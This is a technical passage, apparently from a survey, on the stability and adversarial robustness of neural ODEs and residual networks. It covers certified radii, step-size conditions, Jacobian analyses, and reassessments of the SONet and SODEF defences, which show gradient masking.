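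Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the part of the network before the differential equation, which is the largest factor by which that part can stretch a difference between inputs. For a single layer with weight matrix W, L is the norm of W. An attacker who changes the input by ξ changes x(0) by at most L‖ξ‖ and x(T) by at most CL‖ξ‖.

The final layer computes a score, or logit, for each class k as wₖᵀx(T) + βₖ, and the network chooses the class with the highest logit. Suppose that this is class c. Its lead over a rival k is the gap gₖ between their logits. If x(T) moves by Δ, the gap changes by (w_c − wₖ)ᵀΔ, which in the Euclidean norm is at most ‖w_c − wₖ‖·‖Δ‖. The rival cannot overtake as long as this is less than gₖ. The label is therefore safe from every perturbation shorter than

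R = the smallest value of gₖ / (‖w_c − wₖ‖·C·L) over all rival classes k.

Only the gaps depend on the input, so the constants C and L and the distances between weight vectors can be computed once per network. After that, certifying an input takes no more computation than classifying it.

As an illustration, take the decaying network with T = 1 and slopes of at least 0.1, so that C = 1.28, and let L = 2. Suppose that there are three classes with these weight vectors and logits:

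| Class | Weight vector | Logit | Gap | Distance from the winner's weight vector | Gap ÷ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | (2, 1) | 4.0 | – | – | – |
| Rival 1 | (−1, −3) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Rival 2 | (2, −1) | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2 | 0.6 |

Rival 1 limits the radius, even though rival 2 has the higher logit, because rival 1's score can change more quickly relative to the winner's. The radius is R = 0.5/(1.28 × 2) = 0.196, and no perturbation of smaller Euclidean length can change the label. At T = 10, with the same gaps, C would be 11.6 and the radius would be 0.021.

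The true distance to the nearest misclassified input may be much larger than the certified radius, so a small radius is not evidence that an attack exists. The calculation assumes that the attacker finds the worst direction in the first layer, that the differential equation then amplifies this direction with the worst slopes throughout, and that the result points directly toward the rival class.

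The same formula works in the maximum norm if the sum of the absolute differences between the weights replaces their Euclidean distance. For rival 1 this sum is 3 + 4 = 7, and for rival 2 it is 2. The decaying network meets the row condition, so C = 1 at every depth. If L is again 2, the radius is (2.5/7)/2 = 0.179, so the attacker may change every input value by up to 0.179 at once.

For an image of 784 pixels, the maximum-norm certificate of 0.179 is a far stronger guarantee than the Euclidean certificate of 0.196. A perturbation that changes every pixel by 0.179 has a Euclidean length of 28 × 0.179 = 5.0, while the Euclidean certificate covers a uniform change of only 0.007 per pixel. But the assumption that L is the same in both norms favours the maximum norm. In the maximum norm, L is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of the first layer, and with 784 inputs it can be up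 to 28 times the Euclidean value. A designer therefore needs to calculate the first layer's L in both norms before choosing one.

Because the denominator contains a product, a small C does not make a network robust by itself. De Marinis and colleagues prove that if the Lipschitz constant of the differential equation is limited but the outer layers are free, the network can still approximate every continuous function on a bounded region arbitrarily closely. This includes functions so steep that a tiny change of input alters the answer, because larger weights in the outer layers can compensate for the limit on the differential equation. The same is true if the norms of the outer weights are fixed and the differential equation is free. The network loses this ability only when both limits are in place, because it then cannot represent any function steeper than the product of the three constants.

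This loss is a reason not to require C = 1. *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* therefore aims for a moderate C above 1, by moving a trained A to the nearest matrix with a prescribed δ. Such a C still allows a certificate, but the radius shrinks in proportion unless the gaps between the logits also grow.

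## What changes in a trained network with a finite number of layers?

A network can amplify perturbations even when the corresponding differential equation does not, because its layers take steps of finite size and each layer has its own weights. Trained networks also contain components that σ(Ax + b) does not include.

### Growth that comes from the step size

Without the activation function and the bias, a residual layer computes x + hAx. It multiplies an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue λ by 1 + hλ, so a perturbation along that eigenvector does not grow if |1 + hλ| ≤ 1. This holds when λ lies in the disc of radius 1/h centered at −1/h. At h = 1, the step of an ordinary ResNet, an eigenvalue of −3 meets the eigenvalue condition, but each layer multiplies the perturbation by −2.

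Haber and Ruthotto state this requirement as a lemma for the eigenvalues of each layer's Jacobian. The lemma needs the same clause about defective eigenvalues as the linear theorem. For example, in their decaying network, A = [[−2, 2], [0, −2]], the factor 1 + hλ is −1 at h = 1. The lemma allows this, but ten linear layers turn (0, 1) into (−20, 1). With tanh and b = 0, very small perturbations of the origin in the direction (0, 1) grow by the same factor.

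If λ = iω is imaginary and not zero, |1 + hλ| = √(1 + h²ω²), which exceeds 1 for every step size. For the rotating network, where λ = ±i, the linear layers give:

| Step h | Layers | Time covered | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 1.64 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 32 |

The differential equation would preserve the length of a perturbation in all three cases. Antisymmetric designs therefore need either damping or a different kind of step.

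With damping γ, the eigenvalue becomes −γ + iω, and the layer is stable if h ≤ 2γ/(γ² + ω²). For ω = 1 and h = 0.1, a damping of about 0.05 is enough. For ω = 1 and h = 1, only γ = 1 works. The layer x + (A − I)x then equals Ax, so the damping cancels the skip connection, which passes x on unchanged. If hω exceeds 1, no amount of damping makes the layer stable.

### Verlet, leapfrog and midpoint steps

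The Verlet method avoids this growth without damping. It applies to the Hamiltonian design and updates the two parts of the state, u and w, in turn:

u_{k+1} = u_k + hσ(Kw_k + b), w_{k+1} = w_k − hσ(Kᵀu_{k+1} + b).

The second update uses the new value of u, whereas an Euler step would use the old one. With one unit in each part, K = 1, h = 1 and no activation function or bias, a layer maps (u, w) to (u + w, −u). Six layers return every state to its starting point, and a perturbation never grows to more than 1.62 times its original size, however many layers are applied.

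Chang and colleagues analyse the linear case by looking for solutions that each layer multiplies by a constant ξ. For a single connection of strength k, this gives

ξ² − (2 − h²k²)ξ + 1 = 0.

The two roots multiply to 1, and both have magnitude 1 as long as hk is below 2. Verlet steps therefore still have a step-size limit, but they work at h = 1 for moderate weights. The leapfrog method for x'' = −Kᵀσ(Kx + b), which computes each state from the previous two, leads to the same equation and limit.

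Haber and Ruthotto describe both methods as symplectic and say they preserve the energy if the weights are constant and the step is small enough. In the example, the Verlet step preserves u² + uw + w² exactly, but not the original energy, which is proportional to u² + w². The step also preserves volume for every activation function, because each update shifts one part of the state by an amount that depends only on the other part. A Verlet network that shrinks perturbations in some directions must therefore stretch them in others. The method also does not remove the growth that changing slopes cause in the differential equation itself.

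The midpoint network of Chang and colleagues uses x_{k+1} = x_{k−1} + 2hσ(Ax_k + b) with an antisymmetric A. In the linear case, it is stable for imaginary eigenvalues ±iω if hω is below 1, but damping makes it unstable. For example, the exact solution of x' = −0.1x decays from a starting value of 1, but a midpoint network with h = 1 and an Euler step for the first layer reaches about 54 after 100 layers. A designer who switches from Euler to midpoint steps must therefore remove the damping.

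### Conditions that bound every layer

Two of the conditions that bound distances in continuous time also bound them across layers if the step is small enough. We assume that the slope of σ never exceeds 1, as with tanh and ReLU.

For the row condition, aᵢᵢ + Σ|aᵢⱼ| ≤ 0, the extra requirement is h|aᵢᵢ| ≤ 1. A layer maps the difference v between two states to v + hDAv. Since 1 + hdᵢaᵢᵢ is then not negative, the absolute values in row i of I + hDA sum to

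1 + hdᵢ(aᵢᵢ + Σ|aᵢⱼ|) ≤ 1.

The largest coordinate difference therefore cannot grow. The decaying network needs h ≤ 0.5 for this guarantee. At h = 1, with both slopes equal to 1, it maps the difference (−1, 1) to (3, −1), so the largest coordinate difference grows from 1 to 3 in absolute value.

When Aᵀ is outside the activation function, the layer x − hAᵀσ(Ax + b) is nonexpansive in the Euclidean norm if h ≤ 2/‖A‖². The layer maps the difference v between two states to (I − hAᵀDA)v. This matrix is symmetric and its eigenvalues lie between 1 − h‖A‖² and 1, so none exceeds 1 in absolute value when h‖A‖² ≤ 2. At h = 1, the condition becomes ‖A‖ ≤ √2, or about 1.41.

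Both results hold for any number of layers with different weights, because every layer satisfies the bound in the same norm. For a general layer x + hσ(Ax + b), the Euclidean norm gives

‖v + hDAv‖² ≤ (1 + 2hδ + h²‖A‖²)‖v‖²,

where δ is the largest logarithmic norm of DA. The term h²‖A‖² has no counterpart in the differential equation.

The decaying network shows how this affects a certificate. With slopes between 0.1 and 1, T = 1, and the same outer layers and gaps between logits as before, one can find the worst stretch per layer by checking the four extreme choices of slopes:

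| Version | Growth bound C | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Differential equation | 1.28 | 0.196 |
| Ten layers, h = 0.1 | 1.35 | 0.186 |
| One layer, h = 1 | 2.41 | 0.104 |

A designer who computed the radius from the differential equation but deployed the single layer would claim almost twice the radius that the calculation supports.

### Products of different matrices

In a trained network, a very small perturbation passes through the product

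(I + hD_N A_N) ⋯ (I + hD₂A₂)(I + hD₁A₁),

and, as with changing slopes, the eigenvalues of the factors do not bound it. Take h = 1 and two weight matrices,

A₁ = [[−0.5, 2], [0, −0.5]] and A₂ = [[−0.5, 0], [2, −0.5]].

A₁ and A₂ both have −0.5 as their only eigenvalue, and both are diagonally stable. Ten linear layers that all use A₁ shrink every perturbation to at most 4% of its size, but ten that alternate between A₁ and A₂ amplify the worst perturbation about 1,800-fold.

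When Fernando and Guitchounts removed the non-normal part of every layer's averaged Jacobian in the language model Llama 3.1 8B but kept its eigenvalues, the effective number of directions that influence the final state rose from 7 to 45. When they instead replaced the non-normal part with random matrices of the same size, it rose to about 216. So we can know all of each layer's eigenvalues and still know little about the product of the Jacobians.

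### Do trained weights vary smoothly with depth?

Abrupt changes like the alternation between A₁ and A₂ cannot occur if neighbouring layers have similar weights. Similar weights also bring a deep network closer to a differential equation. For N layers of step 1/N, *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* bounds the distance between the network's states and the solution of an equation that interpolates its layers. The bound is proportional to C_N/N, where C_N is the greatest rate at which the velocity can change with depth and position. If neighbouring layers differ by a fixed amount, C_N grows like N and the bound does not shrink as N increases.

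One of the paper's examples shows that a gap between the network and the differential equation can persist however many layers the network has. The weights alternate between 1 and −1, and each of the N layers adds θ²/N to the state, where θ is the layer's weight, so the network adds 1 in total. The differential equation whose weights move linearly from one value to the next adds only 1/3, because θ passes through zero between layers.

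The same paper proves, for linear layers only, that smoothness can last through training. If neighbouring weights start within a distance of order 1/N of each other and the initial loss is small enough, they stay that close, and the network approaches a Neural ODE as N grows. The paper also reports that adding the factor 1/N to a ResNet-101 changes its ImageNet accuracy only from 77.8% to 77.9%. This doesn't show that the weights are smooth, since at a fixed depth larger weights can compensate for the factor.

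In *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021) measured smoothness directly by training networks of many depths and examining how the differences between neighbouring layers changed as the number of layers L grew. They used weight decay, a penalty on large weights, only for the convolutional networks.

| Network | Data | Number of layers | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
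| Tanh, fully connected | Synthetic data, handwritten digits | 3 to 10,321 and 3 to 942 | Smooth in depth after rescaling |
| ReLU, fully connected | The same | The same | A smooth trend plus noise |
| ReLU, convolutional | CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 8 to 121 | Neither pattern, a few large weights |

In the tanh networks, the rescaled differences between neighbouring layers shrank roughly as 1/√L, where L is the number of layers, and removing the remaining noise did not affect the training loss. In the ReLU networks, removing the noise raised the loss about tenfold, so these networks depended on the irregular part of their weights. In the convolutional networks, which are closest to practical image classifiers, neighbouring weights did not become more similar with depth.

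The difference between the fully connected networks may come from their step sizes as well as their activation functions. In the tanh networks, all layers shared one trainable positive step size, while each ReLU layer had its own, which could be negative and often changed sign from one layer to the next.

Even in the smooth case, the limit is the linear equation x' = A(t)x + b(t) rather than x' = σ(A(t)x + b(t)). As the tanh networks got deeper, both their weights and their step sizes shrank, though the steps shrank more slowly than 1/L. Cohen and colleagues prove that such scaling leads to the linear equation. This helps the eigenvalue argument, because the inputs to tanh approach zero, so all slopes approach 1 and DA approaches A. However, the weights still change with time, which remains a problem for the argument.

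The large-depth limit also depends on the initial weights. *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (2022) shows that initial weights that vary smoothly with depth, with a scaling factor of 1/L, give a Neural ODE. Independent random weights with a factor of 1/√L give a stochastic differential equation, in which noise continually perturbs the state. *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (2023) supports the view that trained networks can also coincide with Neural ODEs at large depth, but ordinary ResNets usually start from independent random weights.

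Such noise amplifies perturbations by itself. Suppose each of L linear layers maps a perturbation v to v + Av, where the entries of the n×n matrix A are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1/(nL). Each layer then multiplies the expected squared length of v by 1 + 1/L, so the L layers together multiply it by about e. The typical length grows by a factor of about 1.65, although the average weight matrix is zero, which meets the eigenvalue condition.

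### Jacobians of trained networks

*Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (Rothauge, Hu and colleagues, 2019) computed singular values of the Jacobians in two trained image classifiers, ResNet-56 and ResNet-110, on CIFAR-10. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches perturbations along a set of perpendicular directions. In most residual units, a large share of the singular values equalled 1 and a substantial number exceeded 1, so these units expand some small perturbations in the Euclidean norm. Each network has three stages, and the Jacobian of a whole stage had a few very large singular values that no single unit had.

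They then followed perturbations of ten images through ResNet-110. One set came from FGSM, an attack that changes the image in a single step, and the other was random noise of the same size. Both mostly grew in the first two stages. In the third, the random perturbations shrank, while the adversarial ones grew sharply near the end. Fewer directions were growing at that point than earlier, but the adversarial perturbations had lined up with the ones that grew most. A count of unstable directions is therefore a poor measure of vulnerability, and a test with random noise can miss most of the growth.

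Li and Papyan (2024), in *Residual Alignment*, found that training can align a network's layers with one another. They studied the Jacobian of each block without its skip connection in ResNets that mostly had 16 blocks. The strongest directions of different blocks' Jacobians coincided after training but not before. In the later blocks, the largest singular value of block i's Jacobian was close to 1/i, and the states of an image moved in equal steps along a straight line.

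If the state moves in equal steps, from ic to (i + 1)c at block i, the block adds c, which is 1/i times its input. If the linear approximation is exact, the block's Jacobian then has the positive eigenvalue 1/i. These networks therefore break the eigenvalue condition in the directions that separate the classes. The growth is moderate, since the factors 1 + 1/i for blocks 8 to 16 multiply to 17/8, or about 2.1. But Li and Papyan report that growth becomes exponential when they evaluate the Jacobians on the boundary between classes, which an attacker has to reach.

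They used unusually strong weight decay, which they note strengthens the alignment, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary ResNets. It also does not carry over directly to language models. Fernando and Guitchounts compared the 64 strongest output directions of each block in Llama with the 64 strongest input directions of the next, and found an overlap close to chance. In the middle layers of that model, 17% to 30% of eigenvalues broke the discrete condition.

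Those are the eigenvalues of averaged Jacobians, and averaging can hide instability. For example, the matrices [[0, 2], [2, 0]] and [[0, −2], [−2, 0]] both have eigenvalues of size 2, but their average is the zero matrix.

### What σ(Ax + b) leaves out

Most residual blocks have two weight matrices and compute x + A₂σ(A₁x + b). The Jacobian of the added term is A₂DA₁, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues as DA₁A₂. The conditions for DA therefore apply to the product A₁A₂, and checking A₁ and A₂ separately is not enough. If the slopes of σ are at most 1, each block multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most 1 + ‖A₂‖·‖A₁‖, but this bound grows quickly with depth. Even if the product of the norms is only 0.1 in each block, the bound for the 54 residual units of ResNet-110 is 1.1⁵⁴, or about 172.

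Chang and colleagues adopted two-layer blocks because they found that the one-layer Hamiltonian design could represent too little. Their version is

u' = K₁ᵀσ(K₁w + b₁), w' = −K₂ᵀσ(K₂u + b₂).

The architecture keeps the eigenvalues of the Jacobian imaginary for every choice of weights. With Verlet steps of size h and fixed activation slopes of at most 1, the linear analysis gives stability if h‖K₁‖·‖K₂‖ is below 2.

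Batch normalisation subtracts a stored mean from each channel, divides by a stored measure of spread and multiplies by a trained scale. Rothauge and colleagues treat these numbers as fixed once training ends, so the operation only rescales the rows of the preceding matrix. If the scales are positive, they act like activation slopes, and a D-stable matrix stays D-stable. A negative scale reverses the sign of a row, which can violate the condition. The step-size limits apply to the rescaled weights, which may be much larger than the stored ones.

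Layer normalisation, which is common in language models, divides by the standard deviation of the current state, so its Jacobian depends on the input. If that standard deviation is 0.01, the layer can amplify perturbations 100-fold before applying its trained scale.

Image classifiers change width between stages, using layers that reduce the resolution and increase the number of channels. The Jacobians of these layers aren't square, so they have no eigenvalues and the eigenvalue condition doesn't apply. One can still bound growth across the network by multiplying the bounds of the separate stages by the norms of the layers between them. Rothauge and colleagues found that these layers in ResNet-56 and ResNet-110 lacked the large group of singular values near 1.

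In a language model, attention replaces each token's state with a weighted average that depends on the states of other tokens, and the weights also change with the input. This can amplify perturbations without limit. For example, if three tokens have the scalar states q, c and −c, and these numbers serve as queries, keys and values, then the derivative of the first token's output with respect to q is (1 + 2c²)/3 at q = 0, which is 67 for c = 10. Normalising the states before attention limits c, but the normalisation can itself amplify small states.

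Fernando and Guitchounts passed one token at a time through each block. A single token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1. Their Jacobians therefore leave out changes in the attention weights and the effect of one token on another.

### The cost of checking a real network

A feature map of 32×32 positions with 64 channels has 65,536 coordinates. Its Jacobian has 4.3 billion entries and takes up 17 gigabytes in single precision. Finding all eigenvalues of an n×n matrix takes roughly 10n³ operations, here about 3 × 10¹⁵, or about 47 minutes on a computer that sustains a trillion operations per second. Fernando and Guitchounts could compute every eigenvalue because their largest matrices had 4,096 rows, which reduces the number of operations by a factor of about 4,000.

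If A is a convolution whose filter wraps around at the edges of the image, a Fourier transform splits it into 1,024 separate matrices of size 64×64. Finding their eigenvalues takes about a million times less work than finding the eigenvalues of A directly. This method doesn't work for DA, because the slopes differ from one position to the next and break the repeated pattern. Checking the eigenvalue condition therefore takes far more computation for the Jacobian than for the weights.

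Iterative methods avoid storing the Jacobian because they use only its products with chosen vectors. Rothauge and colleagues compute these products with a modified copy of the residual unit. For a 16,384×16,384 Jacobian, Li and Papyan use a randomised method that finds the 10 to 30 largest singular values in about 20 rounds of matrix multiplication. Such methods measure growth well in practice, but they can underestimate the largest singular value, so a certificate requires a separately proven upper bound.

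The Jacobian also differs for every input. With 10,000 test images and 54 layers of this size, there are 540,000 Jacobians, and finding their eigenvalues at 47 minutes each would take nearly 50 years. Rothauge and colleagues found that the singular values differed only slightly between images, so a small sample may describe typical behaviour. But an attacker looks for atypical inputs, and even checking every test image would not cover the states between those images. The row condition and the limit h‖A‖² ≤ 2 depend only on the weights, so one calculation per layer covers every input.

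## Do networks built on these conditions withstand attacks?

Most of these networks withstood the attacks in the papers that introduced them, but two prominent designs, SONet and SODEF, lost their advantage when researchers attacked them in other ways. The SONet and SODEF papers reported robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after an attack. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) explains that this figure is only an upper bound, because a better attack might find perturbations that the first one missed.

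A common test on CIFAR-10 lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### SONet and misleading gradients

Huang and colleagues tested their antisymmetric blocks in a ten-layer ResNet with that budget. SONet uses the blocks throughout, while a variant called SOBlock replaces only the first convolutional layer. They trained both on ordinary images and compared them with a ResNet trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that attacks the network and penalises any resulting change in its output.

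| Network (64 channels) | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36% | 61.62% | 24.25% | 11.20% | 15.10% |
| SOBlock | 91.57% | 62.35% | 55.43% | 0% | 11.68% |
| ResNet with TRADES | 76.29% | 45.24% | 44.70% | 39.77% | 65.97% |

Under 20 steps of PGD, SOBlock beats the TRADES network by 17 points, and it also classifies far more clean images correctly. The TRADES network does better under CW and SPSA, the attacks in the last two columns. CW, named after Carlini and Wagner, follows the gradient of the gap between logits instead of the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. SPSA doesn't use the network's gradients, but estimates them from how the output responds to small random changes in the image.

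SPSA has less information than PGD, so it should find fewer errors. It does with the TRADES network, which keeps 66% of its answers under SPSA and 45% under PGD. But SOBlock keeps only 12% under SPSA and 62% under PGD, so the gradients that PGD followed must have been misleading. Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients. SONet's fall from 62% to 24% when PGD takes more steps is another sign that the shorter attack stopped too early.

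Huang and colleagues trace the masking to DOPRI5, the program they use to solve the differential equation. DOPRI5 computes each step with two formulas of different accuracy. If the results differ by more than a set tolerance, the solver retries with a smaller step. The step sizes therefore depend on the input and change as the attack alters the image. In one ordinary Neural ODE, the solver covered the interval from 0 to 1 in two steps, and the boundary between them moved from 0.262 at the start of an attack to 0.244 after 1,000 iterations. Huang and colleagues argue that these shifts disturb the gradient.

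To test this, they trained networks with different solvers, using a larger base network:

| Network | Solver | No attack | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOBlock | Euler, fixed step | 94.41% | 0% |
| SOBlock | Fourth-order Runge–Kutta, fixed step | 92.06% | 0% |
| SOBlock | DOPRI5, tolerance 0.1 | 94.22% | 71.20% |
| SOBlock | DOPRI5, tolerance 0.001 | 94.32% | 63.87% |
| Ordinary Neural ODE | Euler, fixed step | 87.04% | 0% |
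| Ordinary Neural ODE | DOPRI5, tolerance 0.1 | 87.41% | 42.69% |

With fixed steps, the antisymmetric structure gave no protection. The step-size explanation for the masking is less certain. Lowering the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.001 made the shifts in step size about ten times smaller, but accuracy under PGD fell by only seven points, so something else may contribute. CW and SPSA found perturbations that change the label, so SONet is not robust, whatever causes the masking.

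The stability theorem could not have guaranteed the original scores. Its proof is faulty, it gives no safe radius, and it assumes positive damping, whereas the experiments set γ to 0. In SOBlock, it would also cover only the first layer. Masking could explain why that one layer defeated PGD, since every gradient has to pass back through it to reach the image.

### SODEF and stable resting states

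Kang and colleagues aim for a different kind of stability. Their network, SODEF, extracts features from an image, lets them evolve under a Neural ODE, and applies a final layer. Training is meant to place the features near stable equilibria, so that a perturbed image's features evolve toward the same point as the clean image's.

Computing the Jacobian's eigenvalues during training would be slow, so Kang and colleagues penalise its entries instead. If J is the Jacobian at the features of a training image, the training loss includes three extra terms:

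- the speed of the dynamics at that point, which should be close to zero near an equilibrium,
- exp(ΣJᵢᵢ), which pushes the diagonal entries below zero,
- exp(Σ(−|Jᵢᵢ| + Σ|Jᵢⱼ|)), with the inner sum over j ≠ i, which pushes J towards diagonal dominance.

Negative diagonal dominance would keep every eigenvalue to the left of the imaginary axis. But the last two terms sum over all the units before applying the exponential, so they can be near zero even when one unit is unstable, if another is strongly damped. For J = [[−10, 0], [0, 1]], they equal e⁻⁹ and e⁻¹¹, both practically zero, although J has the eigenvalue 1. When Kang and colleagues plotted the eigenvalues of a trained SODEF network, all were to the left of the axis, so this failure did not occur there. An ordinary Neural ODE had many on the right.

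If the Jacobian were diagonally dominant with a negative diagonal at every state, the largest coordinate difference between any two trajectories would shrink, which is more than Kang and colleagues require. But then the network could not have a separate equilibrium for each class. Suppose that p and q are two equilibria, and let M be the average of the Jacobian along the straight line between them. Then M(p − q) is the difference between the velocities at p and q, which is zero. If the condition held along the whole line, M would satisfy it too and would be invertible, so p and q would be the same point. The condition must therefore fail somewhere on the line between any two classes' equilibria, and an attacker tries to push the state into that region between classes.

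Kang and colleagues prove that if the features of the training images fill an open region, they cannot all be stable equilibria, because the velocity would then be zero throughout the region and so would the Jacobian. So SODEF can only bring features close to equilibria. The paper gives no certified radius and describes an exact bound on the perturbation as hard to obtain.

Its experimental results were nevertheless striking:

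| Data | Attack | Ordinary Neural ODE | SODEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | PGD, 0.3 per pixel | 1.56% | 45.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 0.1 per pixel | 3.21% | 55.59% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | PGD, 0.1 per pixel | 3.36% | 22.35% |
| CIFAR-100, T = 10 | AutoAttack, Euclidean length 0.5 | 1.33% | 79.10% |

The two PGD tests on colour images were weaker than they appear. Kang and colleagues seem to measure the perturbation after dividing pixel values by about 0.2, so their limit of 0.1 would be about 0.02 on the usual 0-to-1 scale. They also set the step size equal to that limit, so each pixel could take only its original value or one of the two extremes, and the attack could not make finer adjustments.

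AutoAttack is a stronger test that combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, one looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and one, called Square, needs no gradients. SODEF's accuracy under AutoAttack depended heavily on the integration time T:

| CIFAR-100, T | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD version with cross-entropy | 17.20% | 21.05% | 23.67% | 69.67% | 85.33% | 86.88% |
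| Square | 84.67% | 87.05% | 87.20% | 86.90% | 86.33% | 86.75% |
| All four attacks combined | 2.00% | 4.87% | 4.33% | 30.66% | 78.80% | 79.10% |

Kang and colleagues attribute the improvement to stability, since a longer integration time gives perturbations longer to decay. But that should increase protection gradually, and the table shows a jump from 4% to 79% between T = 6 and T = 8. Only the gradient-based attacks weakened at that point, and they ended up no more effective than Square. This looks more like gradient masking. One possible cause is that a contracting layer shrinks the gradient as much as the perturbation, until rounding errors are larger than the gradient itself.

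A result on CIFAR-10 raises the same doubt. With T = 10 and no adversarial training, SODEF kept 82.81% of its answers under AutoAttack with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5. A TRADES network, which had been trained against attacks measured in a different norm, kept 59.42%.

### How much of SODEF's score comes from stability?

Kang and colleagues fix the weight vectors of SODEF's final layer in advance, rather than training them, and point them as far from one another as possible. With ten classes, every pair has a cosine similarity of −1/9. This choice is unrelated to stability, but small experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that it accounts for much of the benefit.

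These experiments used the equation z' = −CCᵀz for the ODE layer, where z is the feature vector. The matrix −CCᵀ is symmetric with no positive eigenvalues, so the layer never increases the distance between two states. The table gives accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, and every network classified between 91% and 94% of clean images correctly:

| ODE layer | Trained final layer | Fixed, separated final layer |
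|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 20.5% |
| Linear, no constraint | – | 18.8% |
| Linear, never expands | 5.6% | 29.2% |

Adding the stable layer raised accuracy by 3 points with a trained final layer and by 9 with the fixed one. Fixing the final layer raised accuracy by 18 points without the stable layer and by 24 with it. The network with the stable layer and a trained final layer reached only 5.6%, even though the growth bound of its ODE layer is provably at most 1. The attack succeeded because nothing limited how much the feature extractor, a ResNet-18, amplified the perturbation before it reached the stable layer.

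In another test, Kang and colleagues attacked the features directly, which removes the extractor's influence. With a one-step attack of size 0.5, accuracy fell to 0% without an ODE layer, 18.5% with an ordinary ODE layer and 59.9% with SODEF. So the stable layer seems to absorb perturbations that reach it, at least those from a one-step attack.

Kang and colleagues also looked for gradient masking by using transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes a perturbation on one network and applies it to another. Such attacks are normally weaker than direct ones. This was true for the simple linear version, which kept 44% or 51% accuracy under transfer attacks and 29% under direct attack. For the full SODEF network, however, PGD perturbations computed on a ResNet-18 reduced accuracy to 34%, compared with 55.59% under direct attack. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that gradient masking may be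 the reason.

### An independent test of SODEF

In 2022, Croce and colleagues re-examined SODEF as one of nine defences that run an iterative computation for each test image. They chose the version that uses a TRADES network as its feature extractor, with T = 5. Kang and colleagues had reported that SODEF raised this network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 53.69% to 57.76% under AutoAttack with the standard perturbation budget of 8/255.

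That evaluation had included transfer attacks from the TRADES network, but Croce and colleagues found a flaw in how it used AutoAttack. When AutoAttack fails to fool a network, or when the network already misclassifies the image, it returns the original image. The TRADES network misclassified about 14.5% of the clean images and withstood the attack on another 54%, so roughly two thirds of the images used in the transfer attack were clean. AutoAttack also stops once the label changes, and a perturbation that only just fools one network may not fool another.

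Croce and colleagues instead ran 100 steps of a PGD variant on every image, using three loss functions, and counted the attack on an image as successful if SODEF misclassified any of the resulting versions.

| Budget | TRADES network alone | SODEF, AutoAttack transfer | SODEF, improved transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 per pixel | 53.9% | 60.9% | 52.2% |
| Euclidean length 0.5 | 59.1% | 66.8% | 58.2% |

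SODEF's advantage disappeared under both budgets, and it took twice as long to classify an image. With only 1,000 test images, a deficit of one or two points is too small to show that the stable layer does harm. But the improved attack did not use SODEF's own gradients, so an attack designed for the whole network could lower its accuracy further.

This test covers a different version of the network, so it doesn't settle whether the 79% at T = 10 was real. It does show that adding a layer trained for stable equilibria to an already robust network doesn't necessarily make it more robust.

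The same study includes another defence inspired by dynamical systems, which corrects a trained network's hidden states as they pass from layer to layer. Its reported accuracy under attacks with a budget of 2/255 was 34.5%, but Croce and colleagues measured 5.6%.

### Correcting the weight matrix

*Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* limits the growth bound e^{δT} by replacing a trained A with the nearest matrix that has a chosen worst-case growth rate δ. Distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences between entries.

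The algorithm has two levels. The inner level fixes the size of the change to A and searches for the direction that best reduces all growth rates above δ. The outer level increases the size until no growth rate exceeds δ. This takes a few seconds for the 64×64 matrices in the experiments and several minutes for a 1,000×1,000 matrix. The corrected matrix then stays frozen while the other layers train again from scratch, which doubles the total training time.

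The experiments used T = 1 and a smoothed leaky ReLU with a minimum slope of 0.1. They compared the plain network, the corrected one and the form −Aᵀσ(Ax + b), which is nonexpansive for every A. Each cell of the table gives accuracy without an attack and then under FGSM:

| Data | Size of attack | Plain | Corrected | Nonexpansive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.10 | 97.7%, 14.3% | 97.7%, 61.9% | 90.2%, 55.6% |
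| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.05 | 88.2%, 18.0% | 88.4%, 50.5% | 83.3%, 48.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 74.6%, 37.5% | 76.2%, 51.5% | 75.2%, 46.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.010 | 91.7%, 36.0% | 92.2%, 59.7% | 90.7%, 55.3% |

The two accuracies in a cell may come from different networks, because the paper chooses δ by cross-validation separately for every attack size, including zero. The 97.7% can come from a network tuned for clean images and the 61.9% from another with a smaller δ. So although the correction appears to improve robustness without any loss of clean accuracy, a single network may not achieve both figures. The validation results show the expected trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. A real defender has to choose one δ without knowing the size of the attack.

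The retrained and plain networks also differ in more than the matrix A. Retraining fixes the norm of the final layer at 1 and holds the norms of the earlier layers constant, while the plain network has no such limits. Some of the improvement could come from these limits.

A larger correction can work better than a smaller one. On FashionMNIST, allowing changes only to the diagonal of A forces a larger change for the same δ, but it gave 57.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.5% for the unrestricted correction. Subtracting a multiple of the identity matrix gave 52.2%. SODEF's fixed final layer raised the plain network's accuracy on MNIST only from 14.3% to 15.5%, so its large effect in Kang and colleagues' experiments may depend on the rest of their network.

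### Why one-step attacks are weak evidence

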